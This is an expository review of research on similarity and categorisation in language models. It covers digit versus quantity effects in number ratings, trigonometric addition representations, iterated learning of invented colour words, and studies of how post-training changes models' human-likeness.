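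The two separate figures overlap, because numbers close in value often share digits. Without a label, adding edit distance to numerical distance raised the share of variation explained by about 12 percentage points. This increase is a better estimate of what digits contributed on their own. Digits still contributed about 8 points with int() and about 21 with str(). The labels changed the balance between digits and quantity, but both kinds of likeness remained under each label. Some of the unexplained variation could come from properties that neither distance measures, such as whether both numbers are even.

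Three of the models also rated numbers written in base 4 and base 8, and digits mattered in both. For the larger Llama model, numerical distance explained 78% of the variation in ratings in base 10 but 34% in base 4, while edit distance explained 11% in base 10 and 37% in base 4. GPT-4o changed in the same direction. Base 4 is rare in ordinary text, so a model may have learned less about the size of these numbers and rely more on their digits. Base 4 numbers are also longer, with up to five digits instead of three, which gives edit distance more possible values for predicting the ratings.

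Marjieh and colleagues found the same mixture inside the smaller Llama model. They trained one linear probe to predict numerical distance from the model's internal activity and another to predict edit distance. The numerical probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. The two distances correlate at 0.27, so a probe that had picked up only quantity, plus random error, would have correlated with edit distance at about 0.24. The actual correlation was higher, so the probe had evidently picked up some information about digits as well.

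### Choosing the wrong test tube

Marjieh and colleagues tested whether digits could mislead a model in a practical task. They described a chemist who needed a compound at a certain concentration, such as 331 parts per million, and asked the model to choose the more similar of two available concentrations, such as 231 and 357. The right answer was always closer in value, while the wrong one differed from the target in only one digit. The table shows how often three of the models chose wrongly, averaged over both orders of presentation.

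| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The other three models fell between the larger Llama model and GPT-4o. An error rate of 47% is close to guessing, so the smallest model may have handled long numbers poorly in general. A control in which the wrong answer shared no digits with the target would show how many of the errors came from shared digits.

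GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, although edit distance explained 36% of its similarity ratings. Edit distance explained only 11% of the larger Llama model's ratings, yet it made far more errors. So a model that gives weight to digits in an open question about similarity won't necessarily confuse digits with quantity when only quantity matters. GPT-4o may have taken the vague question to be about both digits and quantity.

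### Quantities, codes and dates

Marjieh and colleagues attribute the mixture to the different uses of numbers in text. The model receives the same token whether 911 is a quantity or an emergency telephone number. Numbers also serve as bus routes, dates and product codes. Bus routes 231 and 331 are easy to confuse, and the difference of 100 between them has no meaning. A model trained to predict text with all these uses needs to keep track of both digits and quantity.

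Marjieh and colleagues chose the integers from 0 to 999 because each one is a single token in the models they tested. The models therefore received no separate digits to compare. The token for 331 is an arbitrary identifier, so a model has to learn from context that the number ends in 1.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated where this information comes from by training small language models on different versions of the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. With the original text, the classifier was right about 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 36% when the researchers moved the numbers into unrelated passages, keeping their order, and to about 50% when the model could see only one number at a time, in its original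 context. Much of the information therefore comes from the words around a number, and more comes from other numbers nearby.

The same classifiers could tell odd numbers from even ones about 98% of the time but could barely predict the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is a multiple of five but not whether it is a multiple of three, though neither property is mathematically more unusual. When Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition problems in base 15, the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became easy to predict instead. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, so language models seem to have inherited a bias toward certain number properties that depends partly on human anatomy.

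The way text is divided into tokens can also affect which numbers a model groups together, even when the arithmetic is the same. In models that learned only addition, the remainders were easy to read when long numbers took up several tokens, because each token of the answer then required a smaller sum that wrapped around at 1,000. When every number fitted into one token, what the model learned varied with its random starting point and training method.

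A single word in the prompt can change the grouping too. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate pairs from 1525 to 2524, once as numbers and once as years. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, logarithmic distance explained 71% of the variation for numbers but 49% for years. A third measure, based on how far each year is from 2025, explained 58% for years. For two years on the same side of 2025, it is

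d(i, j) = | log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j| |

By this measure, 2010 and 2020 are 1.10 apart, while 1600 and 1610 are only 0.02 apart. This measure was the best of the three for six of the 12 models. The researchers chose 2025 as the reference year, but a separate search for the years that five of the models distinguished most sharply gave dates between 2010 and 2024. Separate embedding models showed a similar pattern. The pattern could plausibly come from the text itself, since people write in more detail about years close to their own.

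### Circles and a line inside the model

Digits are also useful for calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. The position of a number a on a circle with period T is

( cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) )

and the main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. For 27 + 45, the angles on this circle are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn. Each unit is 36°, so the last digit of the answer is 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 259.2°, which corresponds to 72.

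The researchers tested whether one of the models, GPT-J, used this structure by giving it an addition problem with a wrong first number and inserting the helix approximation of the right one. This moved the model towards the right answer about 86% as much as inserting the full internal state for the right number did. The helix approximation worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

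This structure would explain part of the likeness between 331 and 231. They differ by exactly 100, so they fall on the same point of all four circles and differ only along the line. However, the main experiments covered numbers below 100, and GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers somewhat differently, so it is uncertain whether the explanation applies to them. The circles also can't explain every effect of shared digits, since 331 and 341 share two digits but fall at different points on the circle with period 100.

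Fu and colleagues found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The frequencies of numbers in text have the same periods, presumably because people favour round numbers. The LSTM, an older type of network, had an even stronger pattern than a modern network, yet a classifier could not identify a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. A periodic pattern alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has organised numbers by their digits.

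*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that different models' number representations are broadly interchangeable. Models may still use them differently in different tasks. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) proposes that each task uses its own transformation of a shared structure, which could explain why ratings change when the prompt mentions a year or a string.

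A model may also represent a quantity well and still answer questions about it badly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven small models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, although linear classifiers could identify the larger number from the models' internal activity with 93–99% accuracy. Two of the models almost always chose the second number. When both numbers had the same notation, the models made no errors.

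GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered 94% of mixed-notation questions correctly. Ordinary training on such questions raised the small models' average from 57% to 92%, and training that also rewarded a readable internal comparison raised it to 95%. The errors in the test-tube task could likewise come from the model failing to use a quantity it represents.

### Do people notice the digits too?

People can clearly see that 331 resembles 231, so likeness of digits is not a grouping specific to models. People rely on such likeness whenever they check a telephone number. *Single-digit Arabic numbers do not automatically activate magnitude representations* reports that neither adults nor children automatically process the size of two digits when they only have to decide whether the digits are the same.

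Digits also affect people's judgments of quantity. On a line from 0 to 1,000, people place 398 too far to the left of 401, although the two are almost equal. But this bias gives extra weight to the first digit, so in the test-tube task it would favour 357, the right answer, over 231 as a match for 331. The models' errors favour 231. A person reading carelessly could make the same mistake, but this bias does not predict it.

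The human similarity data cover much smaller numbers. In *A new similarity measure to reveal individual differences and growth* (2018), Jansen, Foushee and Griffiths collected ratings from 84 adults for all pairs of 20 numbers between 4 and 29. People differed in how much weight they gave to size and to whether numbers were odd or even. The researchers did not test for shared digits, but their list included 7, 17 and 27, so a new analysis of the ratings could.

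People's judgments of how alike numbers are also depend on expertise. Murphy, Rogers and colleagues, in *Beyond Magnitude*, asked people which of two single digits was more like a third. Undergraduates' choices mainly reflected size, while those of nine graduate students in mathematics and computer science more reliably reflected whether the digits were odd or even. A model that gives size less weight than undergraduates do might still resemble a mathematician. Without human ratings for three-digit numbers, researchers can't tell whether models give digits more weight than people do.

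In the number game, a player sees a few examples of a hidden category, such as 2, 4 and 6, and decides which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the answers of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 255 sets of examples with existing human data. From a single example such as 15, people extended the category to nearby numbers and to other multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15.

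Bazigaran and Sohn explain this with a model of how a learner might choose between possible categories. If someone picks an example at random from the category, the chance of getting 15 is 1 when the category contains only 15, but 1/20 when it contains all multiples of five up to 100. A learner who considers only these chances will choose the narrowest category. People also consider how plausible each category was before they saw the example, and they average over several possibilities. With four examples, o1-mini came much closer to the predictions of this fuller model. People also relied mainly on rules, with a best-fitting weight of 0.9 compared with 1 for o1-mini, so the clearest difference was how far each generalized from one example.

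The models in the full similarity study date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. A model that works through the test-tube question before answering can subtract the numbers and avoid the error, but shared digits could still affect its similarity ratings.

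## Invented colour words: which categories a model prefers to learn and pass on

Recall may explain some good similarity ratings, but it helps less with a word nobody has used before. If an experimenter labels some colours "tovo" and others "feglu", the model has to work out which other colours are tovo, so its answers are evidence about how it extends a category to new cases. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) ran such an experiment in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, after testing how well models use ordinary English colour words.

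### Thirty-nine models name colours in English

Imel and Zaslavsky used the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey, which recorded colour words in 110 languages of non-industrial societies. They gave 39 models the sRGB coordinates of each chip, three numbers between 0 and 1 for the amounts of red, green and blue. Each model had to name the chip with one of 14 English terms, including "peach" and "maroon". They then compared the models' categories with those of American English speakers.

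Gemini 2.0 and the largest instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, came close to the English system, but many base models and some small instruction-tuned ones produced no coherent categories. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally did better, though an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion weights did poorly. Images of the colours helped smaller models but not larger ones, which sometimes did worse with them.

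The developers of Olmo 2 had released versions from different points in its training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could follow one model as it learned. Its agreement with English rose only slightly during the first stage, which covered up to 6 trillion tokens. It then jumped within 1,000 steps of a second stage, whose data included instructions and replies. Such a fast change may mean the model had already learned much about colour and then became better at using that knowledge to answer.

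An instruction-tuned Olmo model and a small Qwen model given images produced categories closer to those of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the survey, than to those of English. Since Mayoruna text is rare, the models are unlikely to have learned these categories from it. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like colour categories without the particular distinctions of English. But a model that uses only a few of the 14 terms will have broad categories, which tend to resemble those of any language with few colour words.

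### Simple vocabularies and accurate ones

To compare vocabularies of different sizes, Imel and Zaslavsky used the account of colour naming in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018). A language with a single colour word is as simple as possible, but listeners learn nothing about the colour from it, while having a separate word for each of the 330 chips is very accurate but complex. On this account, a vocabulary is efficient if no other vocabulary of the same complexity would give listeners a more accurate idea of the colour.

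The account represents what a speaker has in mind, M, as a small cloud of similar colours in CIELAB space, because people can't tell very close shades apart reliably. The word is W and the actual colour is U. Complexity is the number of bits of information that the word carries about the speaker's idea, written I(M;W). Accuracy is the number of bits it carries about the colour, written I(W;U). The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

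F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. When β is 1 or less, one word for everything is optimal. As β increases, the optimal categories split again and again, until every colour has its own word.

Suppose there are only four colours, all equally common. Red and orange are neighbours, and so are green and blue. A speaker's idea of each colour is 70% that colour and 30% its neighbour.

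| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or orange; green or blue | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| red or green; orange or blue | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| a word for each colour | 2 | 1.12 | −0.24 |

The two vocabularies in the middle rows are equally complex, but the one that groups neighbouring colours is over eight times as accurate. Going from two words to four adds one bit of complexity but only 0.12 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 8.4. The formula resembles the one Shani and colleagues used to score categories such as birds, but they measured likeness by a model's own embeddings, whereas here human colour vision determines which colours are neighbours.

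Zaslavsky and colleagues found that American English and all 110 languages in the survey came close to the theoretical limit. Their average deviation from it was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a rival account that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. Languages differed mainly in where they fell along the limit, which corresponds to different values of β.

An efficient colour vocabulary need not be human-like. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) made 800 vocabularies, each by picking three to ten colours at random as centres and grouping the other colours around them. All were close to the limit of efficiency and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% differed clearly from every language in the survey. An efficient vocabulary is therefore weak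 evidence that a model groups colours as people do, unless its categories also match those of actual languages.

### Passing on made-up words

The experiment with invented words was modelled on one with human participants. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, showed people colours labelled with nonsense words, six examples per word, and asked them to label all 330 colour chips. A random sample of each person's answers then became the examples for the next person, a procedure called *iterated learning*. Each of the 30 chains of learners had 13 generations and used between two and six words. In 20 of the chains, the first person's examples came from a random assignment of words to colours.

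The random categories soon became orderly. From the fourth generation on, the vocabularies differed from the survey languages no more, on average, than those languages differed from one another. To test whether this match depended on more than the categories' shapes, Xu and colleagues shifted the final categories along the range of hues. This kept their shapes but changed which colours they covered, and the match became significantly worse.

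All the participants spoke English, so they might have been reproducing English categories. In a control, nine other people sorted the chips using six English colour words. Their answers were closer to one another than to the chains' final vocabularies. This suggests that the chains were not just reproducing English categories, but it doesn't settle the question, because some chains had only two or three words and could not have matched a six-word system well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out English influence would require speakers of many languages.

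Imel and Zaslavsky used almost the same procedure with instruction-tuned versions of Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 that had done well at naming colours in English. They reused the human experiment's starting examples for chains with two to six words, and added a condition with 14 words. The prompt called the sRGB numbers "features" and did not mention colour. It included all the examples for that generation (84 in the 14-word condition) and the model's ten most recent answers.

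The models' vocabularies also became more efficient and more like human languages, and most of the change came in about the first four generations. Gemini's final vocabularies covered much the same range of complexity as the survey languages and the human chains. The other three models also ended up near the limit, but only at its simpler end, with few effective categories. In the 14-word condition, most of them dropped to simple vocabularies immediately. Of the 20 chains run with four smaller models, of 3 to 7 billion weights, 19 ended with a single word for all colours and the other ended with two words.

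In the first generation, the examples for each word were scattered at random across the colours. The models still gave the example colours their assigned labels much more often than chance, but they extended the words to other colours in a more orderly pattern than the examples had, so the next generation learned from more orderly examples.

### Why a chain reveals a preference

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) set out the theory behind these experiments in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They assume that a learner has a *prior*, a probability for each possible language before hearing any examples. After hearing some, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each language's prior by the probability that the language would produce those examples, then rescales the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*.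 A language with a low prior takes a lot of evidence to learn.

Suppose there are only two languages, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Each learner hears one word, *a* or *b*. Speakers of A say *a* 90% of the time, and speakers of B say *b* 90% of the time. The posterior probability of A is then

after *a*: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

after *b*: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

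Assume first that learners *sample* from the posterior, so that someone who hears *b* adopts A 31% of the time. A learner taught by a speaker of A then switches to B with a probability of about 0.094, while one taught by a speaker of B switches to A with a probability of about 0.374. The chain settles where the switches in the two directions balance, which gives A a share of

0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 0.8

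This is exactly the prior. If the chain starts with a speaker of B, the probability of speaking A is 37% for the first learner, 57% for the second and 68% for the third, and it continues towards 80%. It approaches the prior because the prior affects every learner, while the starting language influences the chain only once.

The same result holds for any number of languages. If the languages in one generation already have the probabilities in the prior, each set of examples d will occur with its overall probability P(d), and the next generation will adopt language h with probability

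Σ P(h|d) · P(d) = P(h)

so nothing changes. Other distributions move towards this one, as long as learners share the same prior and every language can eventually give way to every other.

The outcome is different if learners always pick the most likely language. They adopt A after hearing *a* and B after hearing *b*, because hearing *b* lowers the probability of A to 0.31, which is less than a half. Switches in each direction now have a 10% chance, so the chain settles at 50% for each language. The same would happen with any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9. If speakers used their typical word less than 80% of the time, hearing *b* would no longer outweigh the prior, and every learner would adopt A.

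Such learners can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose the two languages use the same word in half of situations, so a learner gets no evidence about which language the speaker knows and defaults to A. The formulas in Griffiths and Kalish then give A a share of 92%, whether its prior was 0.51 or 0.89. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues more generally that weak learning biases may be enough to produce near-universal features of human languages. A chain that always ends in tidy categories therefore doesn't show that the learner strongly prefers them.

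Language models don't always behave like samplers. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told models how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked for a prediction for 100 tosses. They used the prediction to simulate ten new tosses for the next round. A model that only scales up the result, from 3 in 10 to 30 in 100, applies no prior belief about coins. But the simulated tosses will eventually come up all heads or all tails, and the chain will stay there, which would wrongly suggest that the model believes coins always land the same way.

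GPT-4o-mini behaved like this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains centred on a fair coin wherever they started. When guessing how long a person would live, all the models settled on similar answers from every starting point. Cui and Yu propose varying the start as a test, because a chain whose outcome depends on where it began has not revealed a prior. Xu and colleagues had run this check with people by starting ten of their chains from orderly stripes of hue or lightness. The model chains began from random assignments, so starting some from stripes would be useful.

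A chain could get stuck with a one-word vocabulary in the same way as with ten heads. Once every example has the same label, the next learner has little reason to use another. The smaller models may therefore have collapsed because they gradually lost words, not because they preferred having only one. Even Gemini and the large Llama model collapsed more often when Imel and Zaslavsky removed the model's recent answers from the prompt. For the models other than Gemini, the researchers also used a sampling setting that makes likely answers even more likely, which brings a learner closer to always picking the most likely answer.

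### Compact regions or knowledge of colour?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and were not merely imitating their training data. But Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate and can include whatever the learner has picked up from other data. A language model's prior includes the effects of all the human text it has learned from, so even if a chain reveals a human-like prior, the model may still have inherited it from that text. Imel and Zaslavsky leave open where the bias comes from.

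There is also a simpler explanation, which needs no inheritance from text. The prompt gave colours as coordinates, and a learner that extended each word to nearby coordinates would soon produce tidy categories. Neural networks in general find such categories easier. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment that scored colour categories by how close they were to being convex:

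convexity = size of the category / size of the smallest convex region that contains it

A category of 30 colours scattered through a convex region of 40 would score 0.75. The more convex the categories in a system, the more accurately the learner acquired them.

The coordinates could also explain some of the human-likeness, because sRGB, like hex codes, already reflects human vision. In *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2019), simulated learners with no human text developed categories like those of the World Color Survey when the colours they received reflected the limits of human perception.

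Imel and Zaslavsky tested this explanation by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour program, which gives each colour the label of the closest example in sRGB. In the 14-word condition, the three other large models matched human languages significantly less well than this program. These models' results are therefore not evidence of anything more than a preference for compact regions. The models may not have shown even that preference consistently, since they often failed to recall the labels of the 84 examples in the prompt.

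Gemini significantly outperformed the program in efficiency and in matching human languages. Shifting its final categories along the range of hues made the match worse, as it had with people's categories, but the results for the other models were less clear. Gemini also scored higher than the human chains on both measures, but higher efficiency doesn't make its categories more human, as the random vocabularies of Carlsson and colleagues show.

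So Gemini's categories need some explanation other than closeness in sRGB. The model could have a general bias towards efficient categories, or it could have recognised the numbers as colours and used what it already knew about them. Programmers often write colours as three decimals between 0 and 1. The English naming task also favours recognition. When the researchers gave the best models CIELAB coordinates in that task, all of them did much worse, although distances in CIELAB are closer to human perception, so the models evidently depended on a familiar notation.

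The other result comes from the study's only test outside colour. It used *Shepard circles*, which vary in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. There were 64 circles, combining eight sizes with eight angles, and Gemini had four invented words for them. Imel and Zaslavsky first described each circle by a pair of numbers, but Gemini struggled with these. They suggest that online text contains many descriptions of colours but nothing to connect such pairs of numbers with what a circle looks like. If Gemini had been grouping any set of "features" by closeness, two numbers for a circle should have been no harder than three for a colour.

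When Gemini saw pictures of the circles, its categories did become more compact over the generations, and they reflected both size and angle. This suggests that the tendency to form orderly categories extends beyond colour. But the evidence is only four example chains, with no measure of efficiency or comparison with people, and the simpler explanation also predicts compactness.

Swapping the red and blue numbers in every prompt could be a fairly easy way to separate the two explanations for colour. The swap would not change the distances between colours in sRGB, so a learner that used only those distances would form the same categories as before. A model that associated the numbers with human colour categories would treat oranges as blues and draw different boundaries. That change would be good evidence of inheritance, because the model would be applying human colour categories to words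 it had never seen.

### Words like "grue"

The random categories at the start of the chains ignore similarity, as grue does, but they don't reproduce Goodman's puzzle, in which the examples fit both "green" and "grue". No published experiment appears to test language models directly on a new word with a grue-like meaning, though several related experiments cover parts of the problem.

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people and models extend a property from some familiar categories to others. GPT-4 matched people on most aspects of the task, while GPT-3.5 struggled.

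The definition of grue is also a logical rule, built from "and", "or" and "not". *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models fit human behaviour well in four experiments on learning such rules. People find some of these rules much harder than others, so a model that fits their behaviour presumably shares some of their preference for simple rules. But a learner can succeed by following the evidence when examples rule out the simpler alternatives, whereas evidence alone can't decide between green and grue.

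Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, investigated what a model relies on when several categories fit. They gave five small base models lists of four words from a category such as birds or prime numbers. The models then gave other members of the category a higher probability. To see how, the researchers measured how the first three words changed the model's internal representation of the fourth. They tried to predict this change with the formula

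change = A · s

where s is the average of the four words' embeddings and A is a fixed table of weights that strengthens some features and weakens others. For new lists, the predictions reached more than 80% of the highest score possible for a method that ignores word order. They also worked for categories that the researchers had left out when fitting A. Merely rotating the average, which can't strengthen or weaken any feature, did much worse. A more flexible method that could adapt to each list did no better than the fixed table.

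The models therefore seem to have learned which features are generally worth extending to new cases, for instance that being a bird usually matters more than having a vowel as the second letter. Since these were base models, they must have learned this by predicting text. This is close to what Goodman meant by entrenchment, except that it applies to features in general and not to particular words. However, nearly all the categories in the experiment were familiar, so the result may not hold for one as odd as grue.

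A direct test could show a model several objects with their colours and the dates when someone first observed them. All the green ones observed before a certain date would be labelled "tovo", and the model would be asked whether a green or a blue object observed later is also tovo. Almost any model would probably choose green. A more informative test would add blue tovo objects from after the date, one at a time, and count how many the model needs before it accepts the grue-like meaning. In Griffiths and Kalish's terms, that number reflects the prior, and researchers could compare it with the number that people need.

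## Training models into assistants: two studies that point opposite ways

Studies disagree on whether post-training makes a model more or less like people. Imel and Zaslavsky found that instruction-tuned models generally named colours more like English speakers do. Another study found something similar for everyday objects, but a much larger collection of psychology experiments showed the opposite.

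### Predicting 26 million responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, items and responses in order. In one transcript, the participant has to press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not. The participant correctly presses R for "descentmajor" and "bunkpunk", but mistakenly presses R for "seaplane" too.

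For each response, a model receives everything that came before and assigns a probability p to what the person did next. Its score is the average of −ln p over all responses (the negative log-likelihood), and lower is better. A response that the model gave a probability of 80% scores 0.22, and one that it gave 10% scores 2.30. The fact that "seaplane" is a word does not help predict the response here, because the person pressed R.

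The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the individual scores. Averaged over experiments, instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models by 0.11, models trained for step-by-step reasoning by 0.14, and models extended to process images by 0.07. By convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

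The gap has grown with newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so newer assistants are not necessarily worse at it than older ones.

Post-training made predictions worse in every domain, and most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics. Binz and colleagues suggest that human reasoning depends on rules of thumb and biases, which a base model picks up from text and then loses when it is trained to give correct answers. Psycholinguistics matters more for questions about categories, because it includes judgments of how similar words are in meaning. But it also includes grammar, word association and the interpretation of hints, and the published result is an average over all of these, so predictions of similarity judgments could have stayed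 as accurate while the others got worse.

Post-training might also have made the models overconfident without changing their top predictions. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities scores 0.67 on average. If training pushes its probabilities to 95% and 5%, the score worsens to 1.23, although A is still its top prediction and still correct 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's top prediction matched the person's choice, using experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the only cause.

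The layout of the prompt does not explain the result either. Assistants normally receive text inside a *chat template*, which marks who is speaking. The main comparison omitted this template, but adding it made the assistants' predictions worse.

Further training can also make a model better at predicting human responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights on an earlier collection of 160 experiments, adjusting it only to predict the participants' responses. On new participants, its average score improved from 0.58 to 0.44. When the 2026 study tested the same model on tasks outside its training data, the model beat its base model by 0.28. The loss in ordinary assistants therefore seems to come from what companies train them to do, rather than from post-training itself.

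### A map of 128 objects

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models on 128 objects from the THINGS database, such as a lion, a banjo and a taxi. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, and a program turned the answers into a map with 30 dimensions. The researchers compared this with a map based on the same human odd-one-out choices that Du and colleagues used.

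Turning or enlarging a map does not change which objects are neighbours. The researchers therefore first rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and then calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances remaining between matching objects) / (squared distances of the human objects from their centre)

A score of 1 means the maps coincide, and 0 means the model's map is no better than putting every object at the same point.

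Instruction-tuned models scored significantly higher than the others (t = 5.11, a difference of about five times its standard error). Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor of the score in an analysis that accounted for model size, amount of training data and several other characteristics. It again predicted higher scores when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

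Some gains were very large. Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, rose from 0.14 as a base model to 0.46 after instruction tuning. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights gained less, from 0.36 to 0.49, but an older Falcon model fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

For a few models, the developers had released versions from several stages of post-training:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
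|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion weights | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Instella, 3 billion weights | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Preference training makes a model more likely to produce replies that a person or another model preferred. The two OLMo models then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable reward. The larger one stayed at 0.41 and the smaller one dropped to 0.24. Studdiford and colleagues also list a Llama series, but its stages may be mislabelled. The score they give for the base model matches the score in their overall ranking for Tulu 3, a post-trained version of the same Llama model.

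### Different tasks, targets and models

The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. In Studdiford and colleagues' object study, all the matched Qwen pairs come from Qwen2.5 or earlier. The loss on Psych-201 was close to zero in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 but much larger in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The tasks also differ. Psych-201 includes gambling, memory, bargaining and moral judgment, and a model could become more like people in how it judges objects while becoming less like them in how it gambles.

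The studies also compare models with different kinds of human data. A model's score on Psych-201 depends on how well it predicts one person's next response from that person's earlier ones. The object map summarises the choices of thousands of people, and the models answered each question without seeing any earlier answers.

A study of economic games suggests that training models into assistants affects how well they predict people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller who had sometimes lied before. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. But post-trained models were more often the better predictors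 in single-round games, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the rewards used in post-training, which move a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of or that theory recommends. Such predictions are fairly accurate for a simple choice, but inaccurate for a player who is retaliating for something that happened three rounds ago.

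The tests also differed in what the models predicted, which was the share of people who chose each option in the single-round games and lotteries, but individual decisions in the longer games. This could have favoured the post-trained models on the simpler tasks. However, those models also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, where the target was still one person's decision but there was no history yet, so history seems to matter on its own. The object study had neither history nor individual targets, so its design resembles the tests on which post-trained models did well.

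### Knowing the answer and giving it

Base models could also have done badly on the objects because they did not respond properly to the question. The prompt told every model that it was a helpful assistant and should reply only with the name of an item. For base models, the researchers added the word "Answer:" at the end, but these models might still have carried on with something else. Suppose a base model would agree with people on 90% of questions if it took account of the question, but half the time it picks an item at random. Its agreement falls to

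0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

and the resulting map makes it look as if the model knows less about objects than it does.

Several results support this explanation. Across models, the match with the human map correlated at 0.68 with scores on a test of following instructions, and base models matched people less well than their results on a general reasoning test would suggest. The old fastText method, which can't answer questions, did notably well when the researchers used its stored word representations directly. A base model with 27 billion weights seems unlikely to have learned less than fastText about which objects are alike. Shapira and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they replaced their structured prompts with ordinary language. Base models then gave so little probability to the permitted answers that the results were unusable.

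Poor prompt-following can't explain the results on Psych-201, since it would put base models at a disadvantage there too. But the disadvantage is probably smaller, because the model is continuing a transcript and the participant's earlier responses show what an answer looks like.

The best test measures similarity without asking the model a question. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) entered single words into 32 small and medium-sized models and recorded how each layer represented them. Given three words, they counted the model as choosing whichever of two had a representation closer to that of the third. They checked how often this choice matched that of the majority of human raters on 2,539 such triplets. Guessing would match the majority 50% of the time, and individual raters matched it 82% of the time.

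Three models appear in both this study and the object study, as base models and after instruction tuning. The table shows how closely the models matched the human map when they answered questions, and how well their representations in the best layer agreed with the human majority when researchers read them directly.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, tuned | Representations, base | Representations, tuned |
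|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.13 | 0.32 | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.44 | 77% | 82% |
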